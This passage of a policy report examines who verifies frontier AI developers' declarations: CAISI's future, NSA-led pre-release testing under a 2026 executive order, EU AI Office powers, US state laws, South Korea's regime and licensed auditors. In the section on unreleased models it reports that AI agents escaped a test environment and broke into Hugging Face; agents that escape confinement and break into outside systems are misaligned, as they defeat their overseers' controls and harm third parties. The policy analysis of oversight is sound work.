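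Burns's removal is particularly worrying for a body that depends on expertise. People who know how frontier models work have often worked for a frontier developer. If they can lose their jobs because an administration is quarrelling with that developer, fewer will apply. A company's former employee does have a conflict of interest when testing its models or its competitors', but rules on who may work on which evaluation would deal with that better than a dismissal.

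### Informal reports to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who knew of the conversations and spoke anonymously. Critics feared the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

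The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement, but an earlier report makes it more credible. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a story from the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. The administration reportedly planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI.

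Closeness to the head of government is not necessarily a problem. Leung advises the British prime minister while helping to run UK AISI, and few people treat this as a scandal. UK AISI still publishes research, and its findings appear in developers' reports, so a minister would find it harder to hide an awkward result. CAISI, however, had stopped publishing before the informal reporting began, so hardly anyone outside government could tell whether someone in the White House had softened one of its findings.

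The reporting line would also affect CAISI's relations with developers. They agreed to share unreleased models with a technical centre in NIST, and they may share less if they expect the results to go straight to the president's political staff. But CAISI's results had little visible influence over Mythos and Fable when the centre was further from the White House. A formal duty to send results to the White House, with a copy to Congress, would give CAISI some influence without leaving one office in control of the findings.

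### Bills to secure or move CAISI

No statute sets out CAISI's current duties, so an administration can change or close the centre largely as it likes. The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

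The bill provides $20 million a year, double the current appropriation but a quarter of UK AISI's planned budget. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules that barred the committee from exceeding $20 million. Both reasons may have played a part.

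The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST for another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of Commerce altogether because the department also promotes business, the same conflict that critics see at BIS. Candidates include the State Department, the Pentagon and the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. A move to the Pentagon would give up most of what makes a civil institute attractive to developers. The Energy Department would be something of a compromise, since it runs both civilian science and the nuclear weapons laboratories.

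The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June, was more ambitious. It would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, moved it out of NIST but kept it in Commerce, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills rather than introducing it as one (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September none had reached the House floor, though Obernolte said then that they could be recombined for a vote in December.

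In late November he still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The report gives CAISI's funding as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which matches the June draft better than the version the committee approved.

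Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably makes CAISI more likely to get more money. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the Science Committee according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment. In the Senate, Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

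More money for CAISI would not oblige anyone to act on its results. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July with the safety rules from their draft, would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". CAISI is in the same department, so its evaluations could become evidence for a binding order. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She published an outline on 19 November but had not released new text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

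## Security and defence agencies as the lead checkers

A civil institute is at a disadvantage in judging how dangerous a hacking tool is, because much of the best evidence about real cyberattacks is secret. In June 2026 the United States turned to agencies that hold this evidence. Executive Order 14409 puts the NSA in the lead, alongside the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the government's civilian networks. The order is public, but the agencies have not published the framework they built under it.

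### What security agencies know

If a developer declares that its new model can't break into a well-defended network, a civil institute can set the model practice exercises, such as the 40 that CAISI gave o1, and see whether it does better than earlier models. The institute will find it harder to judge whether the difference matters outside the laboratory. If the model finds a flaw in a power station's software, the danger depends on whether hostile states already know of the flaw and whether anyone has protected the station against it. The NSA learns such things by spying on foreign hackers and defending military networks, and it can't publish most of what it learns.

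A classified test also stays useful for longer. Solutions to public exercises circulate online and end up in training data, so a model may score well from memory.

Another argument for having these agencies lead is that they can act on test results themselves. NSA helps to protect military and intelligence networks, and CISA can order civilian agencies to fix weaknesses in theirs. If staff at either agency discover that a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, they can start looking for it in government systems before the model goes on sale. CAISI would first have to find the right office and persuade it to act.

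American developers recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office assessed them with the developers, and announced on 2 December that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. NSA was an obvious choice because it both designs and breaks codes. But the agencies did not name the affected systems, so banks and other users have to take the conclusion on trust.

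Checkers can have access to secrets without an intelligence agency in charge. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow classified testing, as The Decoder reported, and CAISI can borrow experts from NSA. With NSA in the lead, the people interpreting the results know the secrets first-hand. That is a good reason for NSA to interpret the results, but a weaker one for it to run the whole process.

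### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers. It divided the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
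| Make "such a determination" | NSA director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA director; others from the Pentagon |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same officials as for the benchmark |

Clause (a) covers the first two rows. The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. NIST, the parent of CAISI, can advise on how the test works, but neither it nor the Treasury is among those the NSA director must consult about the determination. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body significant, and warns that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American signals intelligence agency.

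Clause (b) contains the voluntary offer of up to 30 days' access, subject to rules that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks. The developer can also help the government choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, so the government could have the model for much longer than 30 days before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

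The order doesn't say whether the government can extend the period, or what happens if the period ends without an answer. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) argues that the developer should then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also wants a written explanation for every decision and a right of appeal. The order provides neither, and its final section states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

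Clause (c), the ban on compulsory licences, gives developers partial protection. It limits only what section 3 authorises, so another department can still restrict a model under a different law.

### Why the Treasury is involved

The Treasury is an unlikely tester of AI models, and the order doesn't explain its role, but Section 2 suggests a reason. It tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws they find and decide which to patch first. The Treasury is also responsible for the financial sector's cybersecurity. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported in May that Anthropic's Mythos had caused concern among governments, banks and utilities. Because the Treasury has to warn banks about dangerous models, it has a reason to want a say in which models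 count as dangerous.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's influence is another likely reason. He was prominent in the administration's disputes over AI that summer, and in October he joined the president's new AI task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Keeping the clearinghouse out of NSA may also avoid a conflict of interest. NSA sometimes keeps software flaws secret to use them against foreign targets, while a company that reports a flaw usually wants it patched. The Treasury has no such conflict, but its resources for the job are uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

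### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of government review of a model under the new policy, although it happened before the agencies had finished the framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the sequence. OpenAI first told the government about its launch plans and what the models could do. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government about their participation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

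The handling of GPT-5.6 differed somewhat from the process in the order. Under section 3, the government examines the model before the trusted partners receive it. With GPT-5.6, the partners had the model while the public waited for approval, and the order contains no such waiting period. OpenAI attributed the request to the US government without naming an agency, so the case shows little about NSA's part in the decision.

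The request was also hard to refuse. The preview came two weeks after the export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the resulting shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, concludes that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, had reached much the same conclusion by late June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Ropes & Gray had made the milder prediction that a voluntary scheme with wide participation could become one that companies feel they must join.

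The critics are probably right about the pressure. A company that had just seen a competitor's products go offline had a strong reason to accept a delay of a few weeks. But two cases from the weeks before the framework existed are weak evidence for a permanent licensing system, and OpenAI may also have wanted to help infrastructure companies prepare. If the pressure continues, however, NSA's checks will be backed by a sanction that the Commerce Department controls under export law.

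### After the 1 August deadline

The administration says it met its deadline. A White House official confirmed that the framework was ready and that the government would discuss it with industry on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

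Developers know more about the framework than the public does. The Croatian news site tportal, relaying Axios in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft and the administration was working with many more companies. The criteria for covered models and the method of assessing them would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. An official added that the government would not necessarily publish the unclassified parts either. This secrecy makes it hard to establish whether the process is running at all.

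The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI, which tests many American models before release. If developers had to wait for the US government's permission, the institute might get models too late to find faults before launch, or not get them at all.

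NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in late August that the agency was talking to developers to gain "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He did not name the companies, confirm that any of them had given NSA an unreleased model, or say whether the pre-release arrangement was fully running.

"All the models" is also broader than the testing programme. Earlier that month, the White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download and alter. This exception is strange from a security point of view, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but can't recall one that thousands of people have copied. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for the ones the programme covers.

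### NSA and the Pentagon as customers

Kosiba was speaking as a customer as well as a tester. ExecutiveGov describes the talks as part of an effort to acquire and use the best AI systems faster. Access could range from an account on a company's service to a copy of the model on government computers. A copy that NSA buys for its analysts cannot replace pre-release access, because the model may already be on the market when NSA gets it.

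The push to buy comes from a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, three days after the order. He addressed it to 15 officials, including the treasury secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies, but not to the commerce secretary. It replaced a 2024 memorandum that had made CAISI the main contact for developers who wanted government testing and had given NSA the classified tests of hacking ability.

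The new memorandum is mostly about adopting AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* reports that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could bring in new models quickly. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* notes that the agencies are supposed to buy from several companies rather than depend on one.

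The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* (2026) says that agencies must update their rules on testing and risk management. When the Pentagon tests a model it wants to buy, it can therefore produce evidence about the developer's claims. If a company says that its model follows instructions reliably, for example, Pentagon staff can try it on their own tasks and networks. Unlike CAISI, the Pentagon can also use its position as a buyer to require access to test results in the contract and refuse to pay for a model that fails.

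A buyer mostly wants to know whether a product works, while a tester of dangerous capabilities wants to know what it could do for an enemy. A model might be an excellent purchase because it is good at hacking. The Pentagon may also set up a model differently from the public version, and its test results would then not apply to the public version. Staff under pressure to adopt models within months also have less time to look for faults.

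The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the roles can conflict. The department has been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic is fighting it in court. In June, parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so its director may have to rule on the models of a company that his own department is fighting. A developer in that position could reasonably doubt that the ruling would be neutral, even if the testers were honest. At the very least, NSA's testing access should not depend on purchasing contracts that a dispute can end.

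### Who sets the standard and who judges by it

Critics also object to how the order concentrates authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and judges models by it, with no qualified outsider to catch its errors. Errors are easy to make because a model's score depends heavily on which exercises the tester picks, as the tests of o1 showed. If the same agency also sets the pass mark, a misjudgement about which skills are dangerous could go unnoticed at every stage.

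Whether the order gives NSA both jobs depends on what "such a determination" refers to. The preceding sentence directs the Treasury, NSA and CISA to "determine the threshold", so on a literal reading the NSA director sets the threshold. But that reading would take the task away from the Treasury and CISA just after the order has given it to them.

The phrase may instead refer to decisions about individual models. This makes better sense of the division of labour, since three agencies would set the threshold and NSA would apply it. It is also how most people have understood the order. Clause (b) doesn't resolve the question, because the developer there asks "the Federal Government" whether a model is covered, and the agency that answers isn't named.

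The Federation's objection is fully correct only if the director alone does both jobs, but much of it still holds under either narrower reading. NSA helps to build the benchmark, and the Treasury is unlikely to overrule it on a technical question about hacking. If the director's formal power extends only to the threshold, someone still has to test each model against it, and NSA would most likely do it. The unpublished framework may be clearer about who does what, and the government could release that part without revealing anything about the tests.

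### Outside assessors

To address this, the Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are private non-profits that do long-term technical work for the government under contracts that restrict what they can do for anyone else. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience in both AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

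The Pentagon would designate the centres, which would assess the evaluation standards, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation compares this with FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise its use. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would give civilian agencies a larger role. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August, chosen by criteria that nobody outside the process has seen.

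NSA would probably reply that another assessor would use up time and give more people access to secret tests and unreleased models. The Federation accepts that its plan would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon. Much of the delay is also avoidable, because an assessor can check the exercises, scoring and threshold before any model arrives, leaving the full 30 days for testing the model. The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss, although a centre that already handles classified cyber work would add less to it than a commercial auditor.

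More seriously, the centres are independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon. NSA sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre's experts might well find a technical error, but they would be criticising the agency that pays them. The arrangement would be more convincing if the assessor also reported to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, which can read classified findings and don't depend on NSA for work.

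The administration has meanwhile asked companies to find their own assessors. Six signed a voluntary accord in September, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The developers will pay these auditors, which is the conflict of interest that the Federation wants to avoid. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, has said the government won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. The task force is considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

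### Only hacking, and no compute declaration

The order covers only part of what developers declare. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. NSA would also be a poor judge of the biology, because the government's experts in that field work in the health agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories.

The order also does not require developers to declare their compute. A developer that does the 3 × 10^26 FLOP training run from the earlier example need not tell NSA how much compute it used, or even that the model exists. De Mooy suggests that the government combine its classified tests with a public compute or capability threshold, so that developers can predict whether they face a review. With a compute threshold, the agencies would know which models to ask about. Without one, they depend on developers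 coming forward, press reports or what they learn through other work.

NSPM-11 might give security agencies some knowledge of what data centres contain, because it directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA's AI Security Center to help industry protect them. Engineers who work on a site's security can learn how many chips it has, but companies invite them in to keep out spies and might stop inviting them if the visits turned into inspections.

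The NSA can't easily fill the gap by spying either, since American law restricts surveillance of people and companies in the United States, where most frontier training takes place. It could be more useful for checking another state's declaration, because its normal work is finding out what foreign governments are hiding.

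## Regulators with legal powers as the lead checkers

A regulator can order a developer to make a declaration, demand the evidence behind it and fine the developer if the declaration is false, whereas NSA and the civil institutes can test only the models that developers bring them. The European Union has the fullest version of this. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and its powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have laws that impose narrower duties, and several American proposals would have private auditors do the checking under government supervision.

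### What a penalty adds to a declaration

When a developer declares nothing under a voluntary scheme, the government can't tell whether the developer has no dangerous model or just prefers not to take part. It also can't assume that a declaration includes every awkward test result, because the developer loses nothing by leaving one out. If the law requires declarations, a developer that stays silent is in effect claiming that it has nothing to declare, and the regulator can punish it if that claim is false.

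How much this improves honesty depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false declaration would save a developer an amount G, the fine is F, and the regulator would detect the falsehood with probability p. On money alone, honesty is the better choice when

p × F > G

Under the AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If an honest declaration would delay a launch at a cost of €200 million, the company would still be better off financially making it, as long as the chance of being caught and fined the maximum is above one in three. In a voluntary scheme there is no fine, so the company risks only damage to its reputation.

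However, a large fine achieves little if the regulator cannot detect a false figure. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

### The European procedure from notification to fine

The developer in the earlier example, planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would have to notify the European Commission. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and places extra duties on its developer. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the developer sends the notification through a secure filing system that also receives reports of serious incidents. Developers that have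 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also use the system to file a "model report", the closest European equivalent of a capability declaration, which describes the risks they found in the model and what they did about them.

If a developer does not report a model and the Commission learns of it another way, Article 52 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate it as a model "with systemic risk", the category that carries the extra duties. The article also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of these models, so a competitor or former employee can notice if one is missing.

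A developer that contests the classification must keep meeting the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments. The Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 30 times the threshold would have a weak case. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must notify it again after any substantial change to the model.

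Outside experts can also start the process. Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs votes from at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60, according to the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). This protects developers from one expert's hunch, but could delay a warning that only a few specialists can judge.

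The usual next step is a request for information under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that the developer has to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must include the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, so the AI Office can make some of the comparisons described earlier. The example run should have used about 302 gigawatt-hours, so the office would have good reason to question a reported figure of 100.

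Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself if the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk at European level. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers demand a model's weights (its internal values), its source code and access to the computers that host it. The access can include everything the developer's own employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that. Testers can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The developer must remove any restriction that would seriously hinder the evaluation, which probably gives the Commission grounds to demand a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. CAISI gets such versions only because developers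 agree to provide them.

The Commission can order the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't see what the testers tried. A developer that knew the exercises could train its next model to pass them.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a likely breach and a risk of serious damage. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or recall the model.

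### The AI Office, national authorities and outside experts

The AI Office employed more than 125 people in 2025, according to the Commission. They included lawyers, economists and administrators, and only one of the office's units specialises in AI safety. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who do almost no regulatory work. The AI Office has much stronger powers than UK AISI but probably fewer people who can test a frontier model.

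The scientific panel makes up for some of this. Its 60 members advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and their specialities range from hacking to measuring compute. The European Commission appoints them for two years at a time, and most work in universities. The AI Office has named one of them, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, as its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

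The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation, or choose other experts from a standing list. Before selecting an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with safety testing, which could bring in skills that are hard to hire on the Commission's pay scales.

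National authorities have little to do with frontier declarations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office oversees general-purpose models and products that a developer builds on its own model, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. This is fortunate, because many countries are behind schedule. Citing a European Parliament briefing, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

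The AI Office also collects evidence from people outside the developer's management. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint if they think the developer has breached its duties. These companies may be the first to notice that a model can do something its documentation doesn't mention.

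### The first requests for information

The AI Office began by sending letters requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, which seems to be the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, publicly confirmed them.

According to Mondaq, the letters fell into two groups. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, with questions about safety, security, independent evaluations and how the companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance.

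Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is a little misleading, because Article 91 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to "supply the information requested", whereas elsewhere in the Act a company may ignore a simple request without penalty.

The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after disclosures about AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. A spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely on developers' statements (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control over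 models.

Two days later, Arab48 (2026) reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 described the replies as concerning safety, probably conflating the two groups of letters. The Commission has not named the companies, and none of these accounts describes a completed model evaluation or a rejected compute figure. The Commission has shown that it can question companies that had avoided questions, but it has not yet shown that it can catch a false answer.

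### Models that no one has released

The incident that prompted much of this activity also exposed a possible gap in the law. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

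Zhang (2026), in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函*, argues that the AI Office might have had no right to hear of it sooner. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the duties to test a model and report incidents do not apply while it is still testing the model.

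Virkkunen replies that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission's guidelines support her position, since they treat the life cycle as starting with the large training run. The argument works for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, but it is much less convincing for one the developer keeps for its own researchers, which could be its most capable model. The Commission might win the argument in court, but it would be safer if the law explicitly covered such models.

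### The American states

Three states have written their own rules, all of which rely mainly on documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Zhang notes that this total includes later retraining. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

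The filings go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles earthquakes and wildfires. A developer must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This puts California ahead of Europe in one respect, because its office should hear about some models that may fall outside the AI Act. But the office has no right to demand access to a model and no laboratory to test one in, so it must rely largely on what developers report. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than many frontier developers earn in an hour or two.

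New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department has long examined banks and insurers, including their computer security, so it knows how to question uncooperative companies. Testing models would be new to it, and the act does not create a testing institute. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

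Illinois's SB 315 adds a check that the other two laws lack. According to Zhang, developing a model, and not just releasing it, brings a company under the law, and an annual third-party audit gives the state an indirect view of development. An auditor can see logs and test results that no state office would otherwise receive. The audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may examine.

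| | Main threshold | Who receives the filings | Can that office test a model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | AI Office | Yes, with its own staff or appointed experts | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California | 10^26 | Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 10^26 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No testing body of its own | $3 million for a repeat violation |
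| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | Ministry of Science and ICT | Through a state-funded institute | 30 million won |

Congress could override the state laws, and there is no general federal reporting duty to replace them. Some campaigners want one. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by the group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models.

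### South Korea's ministry and its institute

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also use the most advanced techniques and could seriously affect people's lives or rights. Developers of these models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. Large foreign companies must name a representative in Korea whom the ministry can contact.

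When the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect a company's records. Because the Korean AI Safety Institute is part of a state-funded research institute, ministry officials who doubt a safety report can also consult its researchers, an option that California's emergency office lacks.

Korea divides the work sensibly between regulator and testers, but so far it has put little pressure on developers to comply. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. By the earlier formula, a fine this small would not deter a large developer. Inspections and publicity might, although the ministry has said it will use its investigative powers sparingly during the grace period.

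### Auditors under a state licence

A government short of experts can also leave the testing to private firms and check the firms itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in 2019. The government would set the result it wants, such as a limit on how much a model may help a hacker, and license private bodies to find the best way of testing for it. It would take away the licence of any body that did careless work.

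California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve such bodies. A developer could have used a certificate from one as a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. The defence was meant to persuade developers to volunteer for certification, but it would also have made it harder for victims to win damages when a certificate was undeserved. The more modest AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make AI auditors enrol in a public register and let people report misconduct by them. The register would show the public who the auditors are but, unlike a licence, would not be meant to guarantee their competence.

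If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have an incentive to be lenient, because strict ones lose customers. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities that their clients wanted to sell. The European rules avoid much of this problem because the Commission appoints the expert. An American state could do the same by assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a common fee.

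The state could also repeat some audits itself. If it repeats a random share s of them, the chance of catching an auditor who has falsified k audits is

1 − (1 − s)^k

assuming that a repeat always exposes a false result. With one audit in ten repeated, an auditor who falsified five would have a 41% chance of getting caught. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor may do only a handful of audits a year, and the state would have to repeat a large share to deter cheating. It would also need people who can test a frontier model. Licensing reduces the number of experts the government has to employ, but a state with none could not tell a good auditor from a bad one.

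### Ageing thresholds and the developer's own figures

A fixed compute threshold ages in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers pass it, including some whose models are nowhere near the frontier. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Meanwhile better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so some capable models stay below the line. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every T months, then after t months it has fallen to

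C = C_0 × 2^(−t/T)

Epoch AI once estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with an eighth of the compute, about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and would not have to notify anyone.

In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold without a new law and can designate capable models below it. The definition of high-impact capabilities also changes as the most advanced models improve. The Commission's research centre has published six reports on how the AI Act should treat general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. This approach is good on paper, but finding the capable models below the threshold takes a lot of testing, and technical staff are in short supply.

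The reliance on developers' own figures is harder to fix. The developer supplies both the compute estimate and the energy figure in the documentation, so it can adjust one to match the other. The threat of a fine, the whistleblower inbox and the right to test the model make this riskier, but testing the finished model reveals little about how much compute went into it. To check that, the office would need meter readings and cloud records, and Erben and colleagues found that its power to get them from other companies is unclear. A clear right to demand records from cloud and power companies would make compute declarations more reliable than a higher fine would.

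### What compulsory and voluntary access have produced

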